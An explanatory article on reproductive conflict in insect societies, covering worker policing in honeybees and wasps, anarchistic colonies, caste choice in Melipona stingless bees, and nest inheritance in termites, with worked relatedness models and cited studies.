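A honeybee colony may contain 50,000 females, all of them able to lay eggs. Yet the queen is the mother of every female and of 99.9% of the males, as Ratnieks and Helanterä note in *The evolution of extreme altruism and inequality in insect societies*. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. A few do, and other workers eat most of those eggs within hours.

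### Which males a worker should help to raise

A colony can raise only so many males, so a worker's son takes a place that a son of the queen could have had. However many mates the queen had, a worker is more closely related to her own son (0.5) than to a brother (0.25), so selection on her genes favours laying. The queen is more closely related to her own sons (0.5) than to her daughters' sons (0.25), so selection on her genes favours workers not laying.

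The rest of the workers also have a stake in whose egg survives. A worker's relatedness to a sister's son is half her relatedness to the sister. If the queen had *k* mates with equal shares of paternity, this gives

*r*(another worker's son) = ½ × (0.25 + 0.5/*k*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*k*

Suppose a worker eats another worker's egg and a brother grows up in its place. On relatedness alone, selection favours this if

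0.25 > 0.125 + 0.25/*k*

which is true when *k* is greater than 2.

With one mate, replacing a nephew (0.375) with a brother (0.25) loses 0.125, so workers should leave the egg alone. With two mates, the average nephew is as closely related as a brother, and policing makes no difference. With ten mates, the average for nephews falls to 0.15, and each replacement gains 0.1. (These averages assume that workers cannot tell a full sister's egg from a half-sister's. If they could, they should spare the full sister's.)

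Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker is most closely related to her own sons, then to her brothers, and least to other workers' sons. Selection therefore favours both laying eggs and destroying the eggs that other workers lay.

### The same result from gene frequencies

The entomologist Christopher Starr made the relatedness argument in 1984, but he had no model of how genes for policing would spread. Woyciechowski and Lomnicki published one in 1987, and Francis Ratnieks published another in 1988. Neither model used inclusive fitness. In *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), Olejarz, Allen and colleagues extended this approach to any number of matings.

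Suppose a gene variant makes any worker carrying it destroy other workers' eggs. While the variant is rare, it matters in two kinds of colony.

- **The queen carries one copy.** Half of her sons inherit the variant. Half of the workers also carry it, and each passes it to half of her sons, so a quarter of the workers' sons have it. Replacing workers' sons with the queen's sons makes the variant more common.
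- **One of the queen's *k* mates carried it.** The queen's sons have no father, so none of them has the variant, while some of the workers' sons do. Policing now makes the variant rarer.

Half of the workers police when the queen carries the variant, but only 1/*k* of them do when one of her mates did. Let *p*(*z*) be the share of males that are the queen's sons when a fraction *z* of the workers police. If policing has no effect on how many young the colony raises, the general condition that Olejarz and colleagues derive reduces to

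*p*(1/2) > *p*(1/*k*)

More police means a larger share for the queen, so this holds when 1/2 is greater than 1/*k*, which again means *k* > 2.

Nowak and Allen, two critics of inclusive fitness, are among the paper's co-authors, so the threshold of two mates does not depend on which side of that dispute is right. They object that small changes in a colony's output can shift the threshold. Policing that slightly raises the number of young a colony produces may spread even when the queen has one mate, and policing that slightly lowers it may fail to spread even when she has three.

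### The egg-removal experiments

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They chose honeybees because the queens mate so often, and found that workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Fewer than one in a hundred worker-laid eggs survived to develop. Workers treated the larvae of queens and workers alike, so policing happens only at the egg stage, before the colony has fed the young much.

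Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how quickly workers remove eggs laid by other workers. He confined a queen for a day on a comb of the large cells used for males. He then replaced some of her eggs with worker-laid eggs from a queenless colony and returned the comb to a colony with a queen. Every 15 minutes for two hours, he counted the remaining worker-laid eggs. Over three trials with 92 eggs, the workers removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs each minute. At that rate, half are gone in 27 minutes and about 4% are left after two hours.

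To find out how often workers lay in an ordinary colony, Visscher used four colonies whose queens had an uncommon form of an enzyme that most of their workers did not share. A new egg contains its mother's form of the enzyme, so an egg with a different form could not be the queen's. Of the eggs he collected within two hours of laying, 8 of 413 were certainly from workers, compared with 4 of 1,549 among those he collected up to 16 hours after laying.

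These counts are too low, because some workers had the same enzyme as the queen and policing had already begun. After correcting for both, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though the data are consistent with anything from 4% to 14%. Workers' sons make up about 0.1% of adult males. So workers try to reproduce far more often than the number of surviving sons suggests, and policing accounts for most of the difference.

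The 7% is an extrapolation from a few colonies in one summer, and it depends on a removal rate that has varied between experiments. The rate also can't stay constant for the three days an egg takes to hatch. If it did, the chance of any worker-laid egg surviving would be about 1 in 10<sup>48</sup>, but some do survive. Perhaps the difference between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs fades, or workers become less selective about older eggs, or a few worker-laid eggs are acceptable from the start.

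### Why so few workers lay

Very few workers are responsible for that 7%. Visscher dissected 3,176 workers from three other colonies and found that 96.5% had completely undeveloped ovaries. In 1% he could make out separate egg cells, but none had a full-sized egg. Ratnieks had found two workers with well-developed eggs in a sample of about 10,000. A laying worker can probably produce five to ten eggs a day, so fewer than 0.01% of workers, or fewer than four bees in a colony of 40,000, could account for all the worker-laid eggs.

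Relatedness alone does not predict this much restraint. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay if nobody destroyed their eggs. Their model assumes that a laying worker does no other work. Let *e* be the number of layers and *w* the number of workers that only work. One more worker should switch to laying if

(*r*<sub>son</sub> − *r*<sub>male</sub>)/*e* > (*r*<sub>sister</sub> + *r*<sub>male</sub>)/*w*

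The left side is a laying worker's gain from replacing an average male with her own son, which shrinks as more laying workers compete. The right side is the loss from having one worker fewer to raise young queens and males. Without policing, nearly all males would be workers' sons. Males then contribute more to later generations, so the model doubles their relatedness values. With ten mates, a worker's own son has a value of 1, and an average male or sister has a value of 0.3. The two sides are therefore equal when 0.7/*e* = 0.6/*w*, or when 54% of the workers lay eggs.

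The share in a colony with a queen is between 0.01% and 0.1%. Ratnieks and Wenseleers attribute the gap to policing. If other workers will eat nearly all of a worker's eggs, she passes on more of her genes by raising the queen's young than by giving up work to lay. They call the result "enforced altruism".

Workers mostly attack the eggs and not the layer. Policing therefore deters laying over many generations, by selecting for workers that keep their ovaries inactive, rather than by teaching individual bees to stop. Workers do sometimes attack nestmates whose ovaries are developing, but Visscher considered the harm from those attacks unknown. He also thought that laying might take little time away from work. If so, the model overstates the work lost to laying, and even more than 54% of workers should lay without policing.

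Policing in honeybees also depends on kinship. Workers gain by policing because the brothers they protect are closer relatives than the nephews they destroy. A worker that never lays still passes on genes through her siblings. If the workers were unrelated to the queen's young, they would have no genetic reason to protect her eggs.

### How workers tell the eggs apart

Ratnieks and Wenseleers listed how workers recognize queen-laid eggs as an open question in 2008, and it still is. The main hypothesis is that the queen marks her eggs with a secretion from the Dufour's gland, which opens into her reproductive tract. The queen's gland produces certain esters that ordinary workers' glands do not, and chemists have found small amounts of them on queen-laid eggs. But workers that begin to lay in a queenless colony make similar esters, which also turn up on their eggs. *The Pheromone Landscape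 of Apis mellifera* (2025), a review of honeybee chemical signals, describes the gland's role in marking eggs as unresolved.

Another proposal was that policing is a form of hygiene, unrelated to conflict over males. On this view, worker-laid eggs are often defective, and workers remove them as they would anything dead. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this because workers do not remove the queen's dead eggs. Worker-laid eggs are also healthy enough for queenless colonies to raise large numbers of males from them. Biologists have disagreed over whether worker-laid eggs are somewhat less viable on average, but a small difference would not explain why workers leave the queen's dead eggs in place.

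The policing behaviour is better established than the signal that triggers it. Workers respond to something that usually differs between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs, so a worker whose eggs resembled the queen's in that respect could escape policing.

### Anarchistic colonies

In rare colonies, which biologists call "anarchistic", many workers' sons grow up even though the colony has a healthy queen. Estimates of their frequency range from one colony in 1,000 to one in 10,000. *Worker reproduction in honey-bees (Apis) and the anarchic syndrome* (Barron, Oldroyd and Ratnieks, 2001) describes anarchy as a counterstrategy to policing and an example of cheating that invades a cooperative system.

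Beekeepers can spot such colonies with a queen excluder, a grid that lets workers through but keeps the larger queen in the lower part of the hive. In April 1999, a novice beekeeper in Widnes, northern England, asked an internet newsgroup why there was brood above his excluder. Ratnieks visited and found hundreds of male larvae and pupae where the queen could not have laid eggs. Châline, Ratnieks and Burke (2002), in *Anarchy in the UK*, used 17 genetic markers to identify the mothers.

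Of 96 males from above the excluder, 95 were certainly workers' sons, and the last one probably was. Below the excluder, where the queen was also laying, workers had produced 11 of the 24 males. At least 19 workers from at least 8 of the colony's 16 patrilines (groups of workers with the same father) had sons, but some patrilines produced far more than their share. One made up about 2% of the workers and produced 36% of the males that the team could assign to a patriline, while another made up 13% of the workers and produced under 3% of those males.

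In each of two anarchistic colonies found earlier in Australia, by contrast, a single patriline had produced most of the workers' sons (98% in one colony and 84–92% in the other). A patriline that monopolises laying benefits because its members replace brothers with their own sons and the sons of full sisters. When many patrilines lay, most of the new males are the sons of half-sisters.

Châline and colleagues calculated how this changed relatedness in the British colony. In a normal colony, a worker's average relatedness to the males is 0.25, since nearly all of them are her brothers. Here it was 0.193 for workers from patrilines that did not lay, and 0.208 on average for those from patrilines that did. If five workers had laid equal shares of the most productive patriline's eggs, each would still have had an average relatedness of only 0.238. The workers that laid were therefore more closely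 related to the colony's males than their nestmates that did not, but less closely than if no worker had laid.

That may be partly why anarchy stays rare. Once several patrilines are laying, carriers of the trait no longer gain from it, and selection favours other genes that restore sterility. Châline and colleagues still find it puzzling that anarchy has not spread.

The differences between patrilines suggest that anarchy is partly inherited, and breeding experiments support this. Oldroyd and Osborne selected for worker reproduction and produced colonies in which workers from many patrilines had sons. Workers of the selected strain lay more readily than ordinary workers when a queen is present. Their ovaries are smaller than average, so *Sensory Response System of Social Behavior Tied to Female Reproductive Traits* suggests that they lay more readily because they respond less strongly to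 the queen's scent, which normally keeps workers' ovaries inactive.

A worker that can lay eggs still needs them to survive. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control in social wasps* (2020), anarchistic workers produce more of one of the queen's pheromones and lay eggs with high levels of queen-like esters. This presumably helps both the workers and their eggs escape policing, though the uncertainty about the egg signal applies here too. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a clonal southern African subspecies, use similar mimicry in other bees' colonies.

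Upbringing can also make a worker more likely to lay eggs. *Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites* describes workers raised as larvae without the queen's mandibular pheromone. Compared with other workers, these "rebels" have more egg-producing tubes in their ovaries and smaller glands for making brood food. As adults, they develop active ovaries even when their colony has a queen.

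### Colonies without a queen

A colony that loses its queen can usually raise another from a young female larva. If this fails, the colony is "hopelessly queenless", because its workers cannot produce females. The queen's scent disappears, and the scent of the brood fades as the last young bees emerge. Both scents had been suppressing the workers' ovaries, so workers now begin to lay, and the colony can raise thousands of males before it dies out.

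Policing usually stops as well. Without a queen there are no brothers to protect, and destroying an egg that would become a nephew only makes room for another nephew. A laying worker could still gain by eating her rivals' eggs to make room for her own, so policing may continue in some colonies. Châline and two colleagues (2004) reported one hopelessly queenless colony in which it did. Workers of two Asian honeybee species take advantage where policing stops, entering unrelated queenless colonies of their own species and laying eggs there.

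Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that about 40% of workers lay eggs in queenless honeybee colonies, and treat this as a rough test of their prediction that 54% would lay without policing. Châline and colleagues cite a lower range, with 5–24% of workers activating their ovaries. The test is imperfect because losing the queen removes her scent as well as the policing, and because workers have less reason to keep working when the colony can raise no more females. Still, the large rise in laying fits the theory. It also harms the colony, where work continues less efficiently, workers lay more eggs than they can raise, and the layers spend time fighting one another.

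The workers that lay eggs in a queenless colony come from the same workforce that ate worker-laid eggs while the queen was alive. They had functional ovaries all along, and their relatedness to their own sons was always 0.5. While the queen lived, each of them could help stop the others from reproducing but could also lay eggs herself.

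## Wasps and stingless bees: coercion compared with kinship

In a honeybee colony with a queen, workers are related to the queen's brood, and they also police each other by eating worker-laid eggs. Studying such a colony alone cannot show whether kinship or policing keeps workers from laying. Comparing species helps because both relatedness and policing vary between them. If kinship is the cause, fewer workers should lay in species whose workers are more closely related. If policing is the cause, fewer should lay in species where worker-laid eggs rarely survive.

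### Ten species compared

Ratnieks and Wenseleers tested both predictions on nine species of wasp and the honeybee, the only species with enough data. All ten have one queen per colony. They measured policing as one minus the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs. If 80% of queen-laid eggs and 8% of worker-laid eggs survive a trial, relative survival is 10% and policing is 90% effective. For some species, they estimated policing instead by comparing the workers' share of male eggs with the share of adult males that were workers' sons. In several of the wasps, the queen eats workers' eggs too, and the measure includes these. They counted a worker as reproductive if dissection showed an egg in her ovaries at least half the size of a mature one.

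| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
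| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). Higher relatedness was associated with more reproductive workers (0.82), the opposite of what the kinship explanation predicts. This is because workers whose mother mated several times are less related to one another and gain more by eating one another's eggs. Low relatedness therefore tends to produce strong policing, which leaves workers with little to gain from laying.

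Policing normally stops when the queen dies, and the correlation between relatedness and worker reproduction then reverses, to −0.79. Hamilton's rule predicts this when there is no coercion. At a relatedness of 0.3, a worker who replaces an average nephew with her own son raises a male related to her by 0.5 instead of 0.15. At 0.75, the nephew is already related to her by 0.375, so she gains much less, and the work she neglects would have helped closer relatives. *Polistes chinensis* doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the highest relatedness but a quarter of its workers are reproductive.

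Ten species is a small sample, and nine of them belong to one family of wasps, but the correlations with a queen present held after a correction for shared ancestry. Relatedness and policing vary together, so we cannot fully separate their effects using colonies with a queen. Queenless colonies are more informative because they show the same species with little or no policing, although losing the queen also removes her scent. So kinship does restrain workers, but in colonies with a queen the larger effect of policing hides this.

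### Acquiescence

Enforced altruism can look the same as "voluntary" altruism, which selection would favour without any coercion. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, modelled "acquiescence", in which workers stop trying to reproduce because their attempts would nearly always fail. An observer would see workers with inactive ovaries, few worker-laid eggs and therefore little policing. The colony would seem to need no enforcement, even though enforcement is why the workers stopped trying to reproduce.

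Consider a colony of *n* workers, none of which lays. The queen lays male eggs *q* times as fast as a laying worker would, and worker-laid eggs survive at a fraction *S* of the rate of queen-laid eggs. If one worker starts to lay, her sons replace about *S*/*q* of the queen's sons. If she also stops working, the colony raises 1/*n* fewer young queens and males. Selection favours laying if

(*S*/*q*) × (0.5 − 0.25) > (1/*n*) × (0.25 + *r*)

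where *r* is the average relatedness between sisters. The left side is her gain from replacing brothers with sons, and the right side is her loss from the missing brothers and sisters. Complete restraint therefore requires

*S* < (1 + 4*r*) × *q*/*n*

For the European hornet, Wenseleers and his co-authors use 400 workers, a queen who lays 2.5 times as fast as a worker, and a relatedness of 0.67. The limit is 3.68 × 2.5/400 = 0.023, so no worker should lay if policing is more than 97.7% effective. The model predicts that about 19% would lay without policing. The measured effectiveness in hornets is 98%, just over the threshold, and under 3% of workers are reproductive. The model also fits common wasps. It predicts that about a third of their workers would lay without policing, but policing removes nearly all worker-laid eggs and only about 1% of workers have active ovaries.

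The honeybee fits less well. With 35,000 workers, a queen who lays 25 times as fast as a worker, and a relatedness of 0.3, the limit on *S* is 2.2 × 25/35,000, or about 0.0016, so policing would have to be more than 99.8% effective. The measured 98.4% leaves worker-laid eggs with ten times the survival that the model allows. At that figure, the model predicts that about half the workers should lay, but fewer than one in a thousand do. Some of the gap may come from measurement, since it takes hundreds of eggs to tell a survival rate of 0.2% from one of 2%. But the estimates would have to be far off to explain all of it, and policing would have to be even more effective if laying takes little time away from work. Policing probably favours restraint in honeybees, but on these numbers it isn't enough to explain why so few workers lay.

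Acquiescence could become permanent. Workers of the leafcutter ant *Atta* cannot lay viable eggs, and those of several other ants and some stingless bees have lost their ovaries. Policing among their ancestors might have made ovaries useless, but nobody knows whether those ancestors policed, so Wenseleers and colleagues could not test the idea.

### The efficiency explanation

Policing could also spread because worker reproduction reduces the colony's output, as it does in queenless honeybee colonies. In colonies with a queen, workers may also replace her female eggs with their own male eggs. If policing prevents enough of this loss, it can benefit workers even when the eggs they destroy are more closely related to them than the brothers that replace them.

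Suppose the queen mated once and her colony raises 100 young queens and 100 males. If all the males are workers' sons, the brood is worth 100 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.375 = 112.5 to a worker. If they are all the queen's sons, it is worth 75 + 25 = 100. Selection then favors policing if it raises total output by more than 12.5%. This argument still uses Hamilton's rule, but it depends on costs and benefits, not on whether workers are more closely related to brothers than to nephews.

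Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared the two explanations using genetic data on 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). For each species, they calculated workers' relatedness to workers' sons minus their relatedness to the queen's sons. If relatedness determines who produces the males, workers should do so in species where this difference is positive, and the queen should where it is negative.

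The difference in relatedness was not significantly associated with the share of males that were workers' sons, and the trend was slightly opposite to the prediction. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's sons, yet in 30 of those 43 they produced under 10% of the males. Comparisons within species were similar, with only the saxon wasp matching the prediction and four ants contradicting it. In three of those ants, including *Formica exsecta*, workers adjust the sex ratio to relatedness, so they can apparently detect differences in relatedness but don't change who lays the male eggs in response.

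Hammond and Keller concluded that species differ mainly because worker reproduction reduces colony efficiency more in some than in others, but they stressed that kinship may also matter. Their test was good at detecting a large effect of relatedness but only moderately good at detecting a medium one. They had no direct measurements of the efficiency loss for most species, so their case for efficiency rests largely on the failure of relatedness to explain the differences.

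Better data strengthened the case for relatedness again. In *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp*, Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues studied the red wasp because its queens mate less often than those of related species. The effective number of mates was 1.5, below the threshold of two at which relatedness starts to favour policing. Workers' sons made up 11% of the males, compared with under 1% in four related species whose queens have more mates, and workers policed less. In their summary of the saxon wasp data, workers produced 48% of the males in colonies where the queen had mated once and 4% where she had mated more than once, though these figures come from only nine colonies.

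Ratnieks and Wenseleers then published a larger comparison in 2006. Across 48 species of ants, bees and wasps, worker policing was more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Queen policing showed the reverse pattern. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Both results held after a correction for shared ancestry.

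A hundredfold difference is strong evidence that relatedness matters, but on relatedness alone, most males in the second group should be workers' sons, and only 14% are. The queen causes some of the shortfall by eating workers' eggs herself. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation remains unexplained and that policing must have other benefits in some species. For example, attacks on laying workers may make them return to work, and removing male eggs lets workers raise more females. In some species, the workers that police also lay eggs.

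Workers of the common wasp and the hornet destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs, though they gain nothing in relatedness by replacing other workers' sons with brothers, so another benefit is needed to explain this. A common wasp worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is about 0.255, almost the same as the 0.25 for a brother. In the hornet, the figures are 0.34 and 0.25, so the replacement is a genetic loss. Policing also occurs in some ants whose workers are clones.

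### Stingless bees that choose their own caste

Conflict over male eggs is between adults, but a female larva also has a stake in whether she becomes a worker or a queen. In honeybees, the adults decide by building a few special queen cells and feeding the larvae in them differently. Adults have no such control in *Melipona*, a genus of tropical stingless bees. Queens are no larger than workers, and both develop in identical cells. Workers stock each cell with food, the queen lays an egg in it, and the workers seal it. Every female larva has enough food to become either caste, so adults cannot force her to become a worker.

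*Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2004) treats the workforce as a shared resource. A colony reproduces when a queen leaves with a swarm of workers, so a larva that becomes a queen has a chance of heading a colony. If too many larvae become queens, too few workers remain to raise males or form swarms. When biologists say a larva can "choose her own caste", they mean only that her development depends on her own genes and not on what the adults do.

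Wenseleers, Ratnieks and Billen (2003), in *Caste fate conflict in swarm-founding social Hymenoptera*, analysed how many larvae should become queens. Let *R*<sub>f</sub> be a larva's relatedness to the sister queens that the colony raises, and *R*<sub>m</sub> her relatedness to its males. If a fraction *g* of female larvae already become queens, the benefit and cost of one more are equal when

(1 − *R*<sub>f</sub>)/*g* = (*R*<sub>f</sub> + *R*<sub>m</sub>)/(1 − *g*)

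A larva that becomes a queen may take the place of a sister queen, which gains 1 − *R*<sub>f</sub>, but the chance of this shrinks as more queens compete. The colony also has one worker fewer, and the loss falls on the sister queens and males it would have raised. Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (1 − *R*<sub>f</sub>)/(1 + *R*<sub>m</sub>)

*Melipona* queens normally mate once, so *R*<sub>f</sub> is 0.75. If all the males are the queen's sons, *R*<sub>m</sub> is 0.25, and the predicted share of queens is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If all the males are workers' sons, *R*<sub>m</sub> is 0.75 (twice the usual 0.375, because males then contribute more to later generations), and the predicted share is 0.25/1.75, or about 14%. Fewer larvae should become queens in the second case because excess queens would harm closer relatives.

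Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared these predictions with published counts from four species and found that between 5.1% and 15.8% of females became queens. The share was highest where the queen produced all the males and lowest where workers produced nearly all of them. This was early evidence, from only four species, that kinship can limit selfish behaviour where coercion cannot.

The counts were also lower than the predictions. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, traced the gap to the assumption that if 10% of females become queens, the colony produces 10% fewer swarms. A colony can grow only after replacing workers that die, so a small loss of new workers reduces growth by a larger percentage. With their average measurements of cell building and worker deaths, a colony in which 10% of females become queens grows about 22% more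 slowly, and at 45% it stops growing. The table gives their estimates for the same four species alongside the earlier counts.

| Species | Males that are workers' sons | Original prediction | Revised prediction | 2004 count of queens | 2024 estimate of queens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M. beecheii* | 0.9% | 20.0% | 11.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| *M. subnitida* | 35.6% | 18.4% | 10.4% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
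| *M. quadrifasciata* | 63.6% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| *M. favosa* | 94.9% | 14.7% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 7.8% |

For eight species with suitable data, the revised model predicts an average of about 10%. The observed average is 8.4% for those species and 9.7% across 21 species. The match is impressive for a model of social behaviour, but Ferreira and colleagues built the model to resolve a known discrepancy, and the uncertainty in their measurements would allow anything from 5% to 13%. The new estimates also weaken the evidence that kinship explains differences *between* the species. *M. beecheii* still has the most queens, but the other three are now nearly equal, and Ferreira and colleagues consider the data too imprecise to compare individual species.

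A *Melipona* colony needs only one or two new queens a year. The surplus queens cannot work or found a colony alone, and workers kill most of them or drive them out soon after they emerge. Only about 0.07% of females become queens in honeybees and in stingless bees whose workers control caste. Because other stingless bees face the same risk of losing their queen, this is evidence against some biologists' suggestion that *Melipona* produces the surplus as insurance.

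Surplus queens might instead take over unrelated nests nearby, as they do in at least one *Melipona* species. Adult workers could then benefit from producing surplus queens, and might do so by adding a chemical, geraniol, to the larvae's cells. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees revisited* (2022) tested both ideas in *M. beecheii*, using genetic markers to look for foreign queens. It found no takeovers and no effect of geraniol, which supports the view that the larvae determine their own caste. Ricardo Caliari Oliveira, who worked on the study, said in the Royal Society's *Revisiting a trage bee* (2022) that he had expected frequent takeovers and was surprised to find none.

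Killing surplus queens doesn't deter larvae from becoming queens, because the colony must still take its next queen from the same group. It also comes too late to recover the lost labour. The stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata* shows what happens when workers can discriminate between queens. It raises full-sized queens in large cells, but some larvae in worker cells become "dwarf queens". Workers kill most of these dwarfs, which also lay fewer eggs than full-sized queens. Dwarfs make up 86% of the queens raised but head only 22% of colonies, so each has about 4.6% of a full-sized queen's chance of heading one. Only 0.6% of the females in worker cells become dwarf queens, even though these females are as closely related to their sisters as *Melipona* larvae are.

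## Termites: conflict over who inherits the nest

Termites are social cockroaches that evolved colony life separately from ants, bees and wasps. Both sexes have two copies of each gene, so if the king and queen are unrelated, every worker is as related to its siblings as to any offspring it might have, with a relatedness of 0.5 to each. Korb (2008), in *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?*, points out that this equality removes the conflicts over sex ratios and workers' sons that haplodiploidy causes. But in many termites a helper can mature and take over the nest when the king or queen dies, though only a few ever get the chance.

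### Termite castes

Most colonies begin when a winged male and female pair up after a mating flight and start a nest. Their young hatch as small, mobile versions of the adults. In species that live inside the wood they eat, a helper can grow wings over several moults and leave to found a colony, or become a sterile soldier in two moults. It can also become a "neotenic" in a single moult, as *Molecular basis for the reproductive division of labour in a lower termite* describes. Neotenics never grow full wings, and they breed in the nest where they hatched.

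Species that forage outside the nest have true workers, which feed the young and can never grow wings. The Termitidae, or "higher" termites, are one family of this kind and include more than 75% of termite species. Some of their queens lay up to 40,000 eggs a day.

Biologists have looked for a termite equivalent of the 0.75 relatedness between sisters in ants and bees. Stephen Bartz suggested that colonies become inbred as relatives replace the founders, and that winged termites from different inbred colonies then pair up. Each pair's young would be genetically very similar, and so more closely related to their siblings than to their own offspring. According to *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites*, the theory's assumptions fail in most termite groups.

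Some termite helpers do hardly any work. In *Workers of a drywood termite do not work*, Korb (2007) studied *Cryptotermes secundus*, which lives in dead mangrove trees near Darwin, Australia. She increased the number of eggs and young larvae in eight colonies by about a fifth, left eight colonies unchanged, and added termites of all ages to another eight. If helpers stay to raise siblings, fewer should leave when there are more young. Fewer did leave the colonies with extra young (an average of 9.6, compared with 15.5 and 14.2 in the other two groups), but colonies varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

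Korb's observations are stronger evidence. In more than 300 hours of observing more than 600 termites, she never saw a helper feed or groom the youngest larvae. Older helpers groomed and fed one another, but each received about as much as it gave. She concluded that helpers stay because the nest is safe and full of food, and because they may inherit it.

### Competition among heirs

Neotenics occur in over 60% of the genera of "lower" termites (all those outside the Termitidae) and in about 13% of higher termite genera, according to *Diversity of Termite Breeding Systems* (Vargo, 2019). They usually lay fewer eggs than a founding queen, but a colony may have many of them. Neotenics let the colony outlive its founders, but they usually inbreed.

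Suppose both founders die and two of their offspring breed with each other. Each heir passes a given gene copy to half of its young. Its mate, a sibling, has a 0.5 chance of carrying the same copy and so passes it to a quarter of them on average. Each of the young therefore receives an average of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 copies. If two other siblings inherit the nest instead, each passes on the copy with probability 0.25, for an average of 0.5. A helper therefore gains one and a half times as much genetically by inheriting the nest itself, ignoring any harm from inbreeding. Raising a sibling also means raising a future rival, which reduces the genetic benefit of helping.

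Given these stakes, succession in *C. secundus* is surprisingly calm. Hoffmann and Korb (2011), in *Is there conflict over direct reproduction in lower termite colonies?*, saw no open conflict at first when colonies replaced their royal pair, but colony members killed some of the new neotenics. The helpers that inherited the nest had butted their nestmates more than other helpers had. The heirs that kept the position fed their nestmates more (with fluid from the anus) than those that died.

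Hoffmann and Korb suggest that this feeding is an honest signal of good condition. Charles Darwin University's *How little brains solve big problems in termite colonies* (2025), a summary of a later review by Korb, makes the stronger claim that heirs succeed only if they feed their nestmates a lot, and otherwise die. But the evidence is a correlation, and healthy termites might both feed others more and survive attacks better.

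Timing also limits the number of rivals. A helper seems able to respond to a missing king or queen only during a short phase between moults. All helpers pass through this phase, but only one or a few are in it at any moment. Korb calls this process "fair" because each helper has a similar chance and cannot easily cheat. Sometimes a single heir develops and apparently prevents others from doing so, and sometimes several develop and fight until one pair remains.

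In *Cooperative policing behaviour regulates reproductive division of labour in a termite*, Sun, Hampton and colleagues (2020) found that an older neotenic (a replacement reproductive) in the eastern subterranean termite bites a younger one and makes alarm movements, and workers then eat the injured rival. The older neotenic gains by removing a competitor. A worker that is a full sibling of both is equally related to either one's young, so helping to kill one does not make it more closely related to the young it helps raise, as policing does for a honeybee worker. The termite worker does get food, and it may also benefit if the fight ends sooner.

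### When unrelated colonies merge

Several pairs of dampwood termites, *Zootermopsis nevadensis*, often settle in the same fallen tree. As they grow, the colonies meet and fight, and kings and queens often die. The survivors may then merge into one colony. Philip Johns and colleagues staged such encounters for their 2009 paper *Nonrelatives inherit colony resources in a primitive termite* and found that replacement breeders could come from either family or both, and that breeders from different families sometimes mated. A family that had lost its king and queen could still supply heirs to the combined nest.

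In *Genetic analysis of parentage of replacement reproductives and alates*, Howard, Johns and colleagues (2007) followed merged colonies for longer. They paired colonies of similar size and used genetic markers to identify each termite's family. When they removed replacement breeders as soon as they appeared, both families went on to produce more. In colonies left undisturbed for one or two years, most replacements and winged young were offspring of the original founders, but some came from inbreeding or from crosses between the families. The outcome depended partly on which founders had survived.

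Colonies often merge in the wild too. In *Frequent colony fusions provide opportunities for helpers to become reproductives* (2013), the same group found mixed families in 10 of 30 wild colonies. Barbara Thorne, a member of the group, had proposed with other colleagues that encounters between colonies favoured the evolution of helpers. Under this "accelerated inheritance" hypothesis, a young termite that stays at home may have a better chance of breeding after a fight between colonies than if it had left to found a colony alone.

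About a quarter of wild *C. secundus* colonies are mergers in which both breeders of one family have died. Their surviving offspring live with unrelated young but are no more likely to leave. They leave more often when food runs low, so they can adjust to worse conditions. For these helpers, a safe nest and a chance of inheriting it seem to matter more than relatedness to the brood.

*C. secundus* helpers feed nestmates regardless of kinship when food is plentiful, but direct more of their feeding towards closer relatives when it is scarce.

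Soldiers pose a further problem for merged colonies, because they protect both families but only one family bears the cost of producing each soldier. Padget, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing the cost?*, modelled this. Before a merger, a colony that invests a share *I* of its resources in soldiers has reproductive output

*W* = (1 − *cI*)(1 + *bI*)

where *c* is the cost of soldiers in lost winged young and *b* is the benefit to the survival of those that remain. Output is highest when *I* = ½(1/*c* − 1/*b*). With *c* = 1 and *b* = 10, a colony should invest 45% in soldiers.

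If two equal colonies merge and the costs and benefits stay the same, only half of each soldier's protection goes to the family that produced it. Each family's best investment in soldiers, given what the other does, falls from 45% to about 27%. Each family's output then falls by about 11%, although both would do better if they kept investing 45%.

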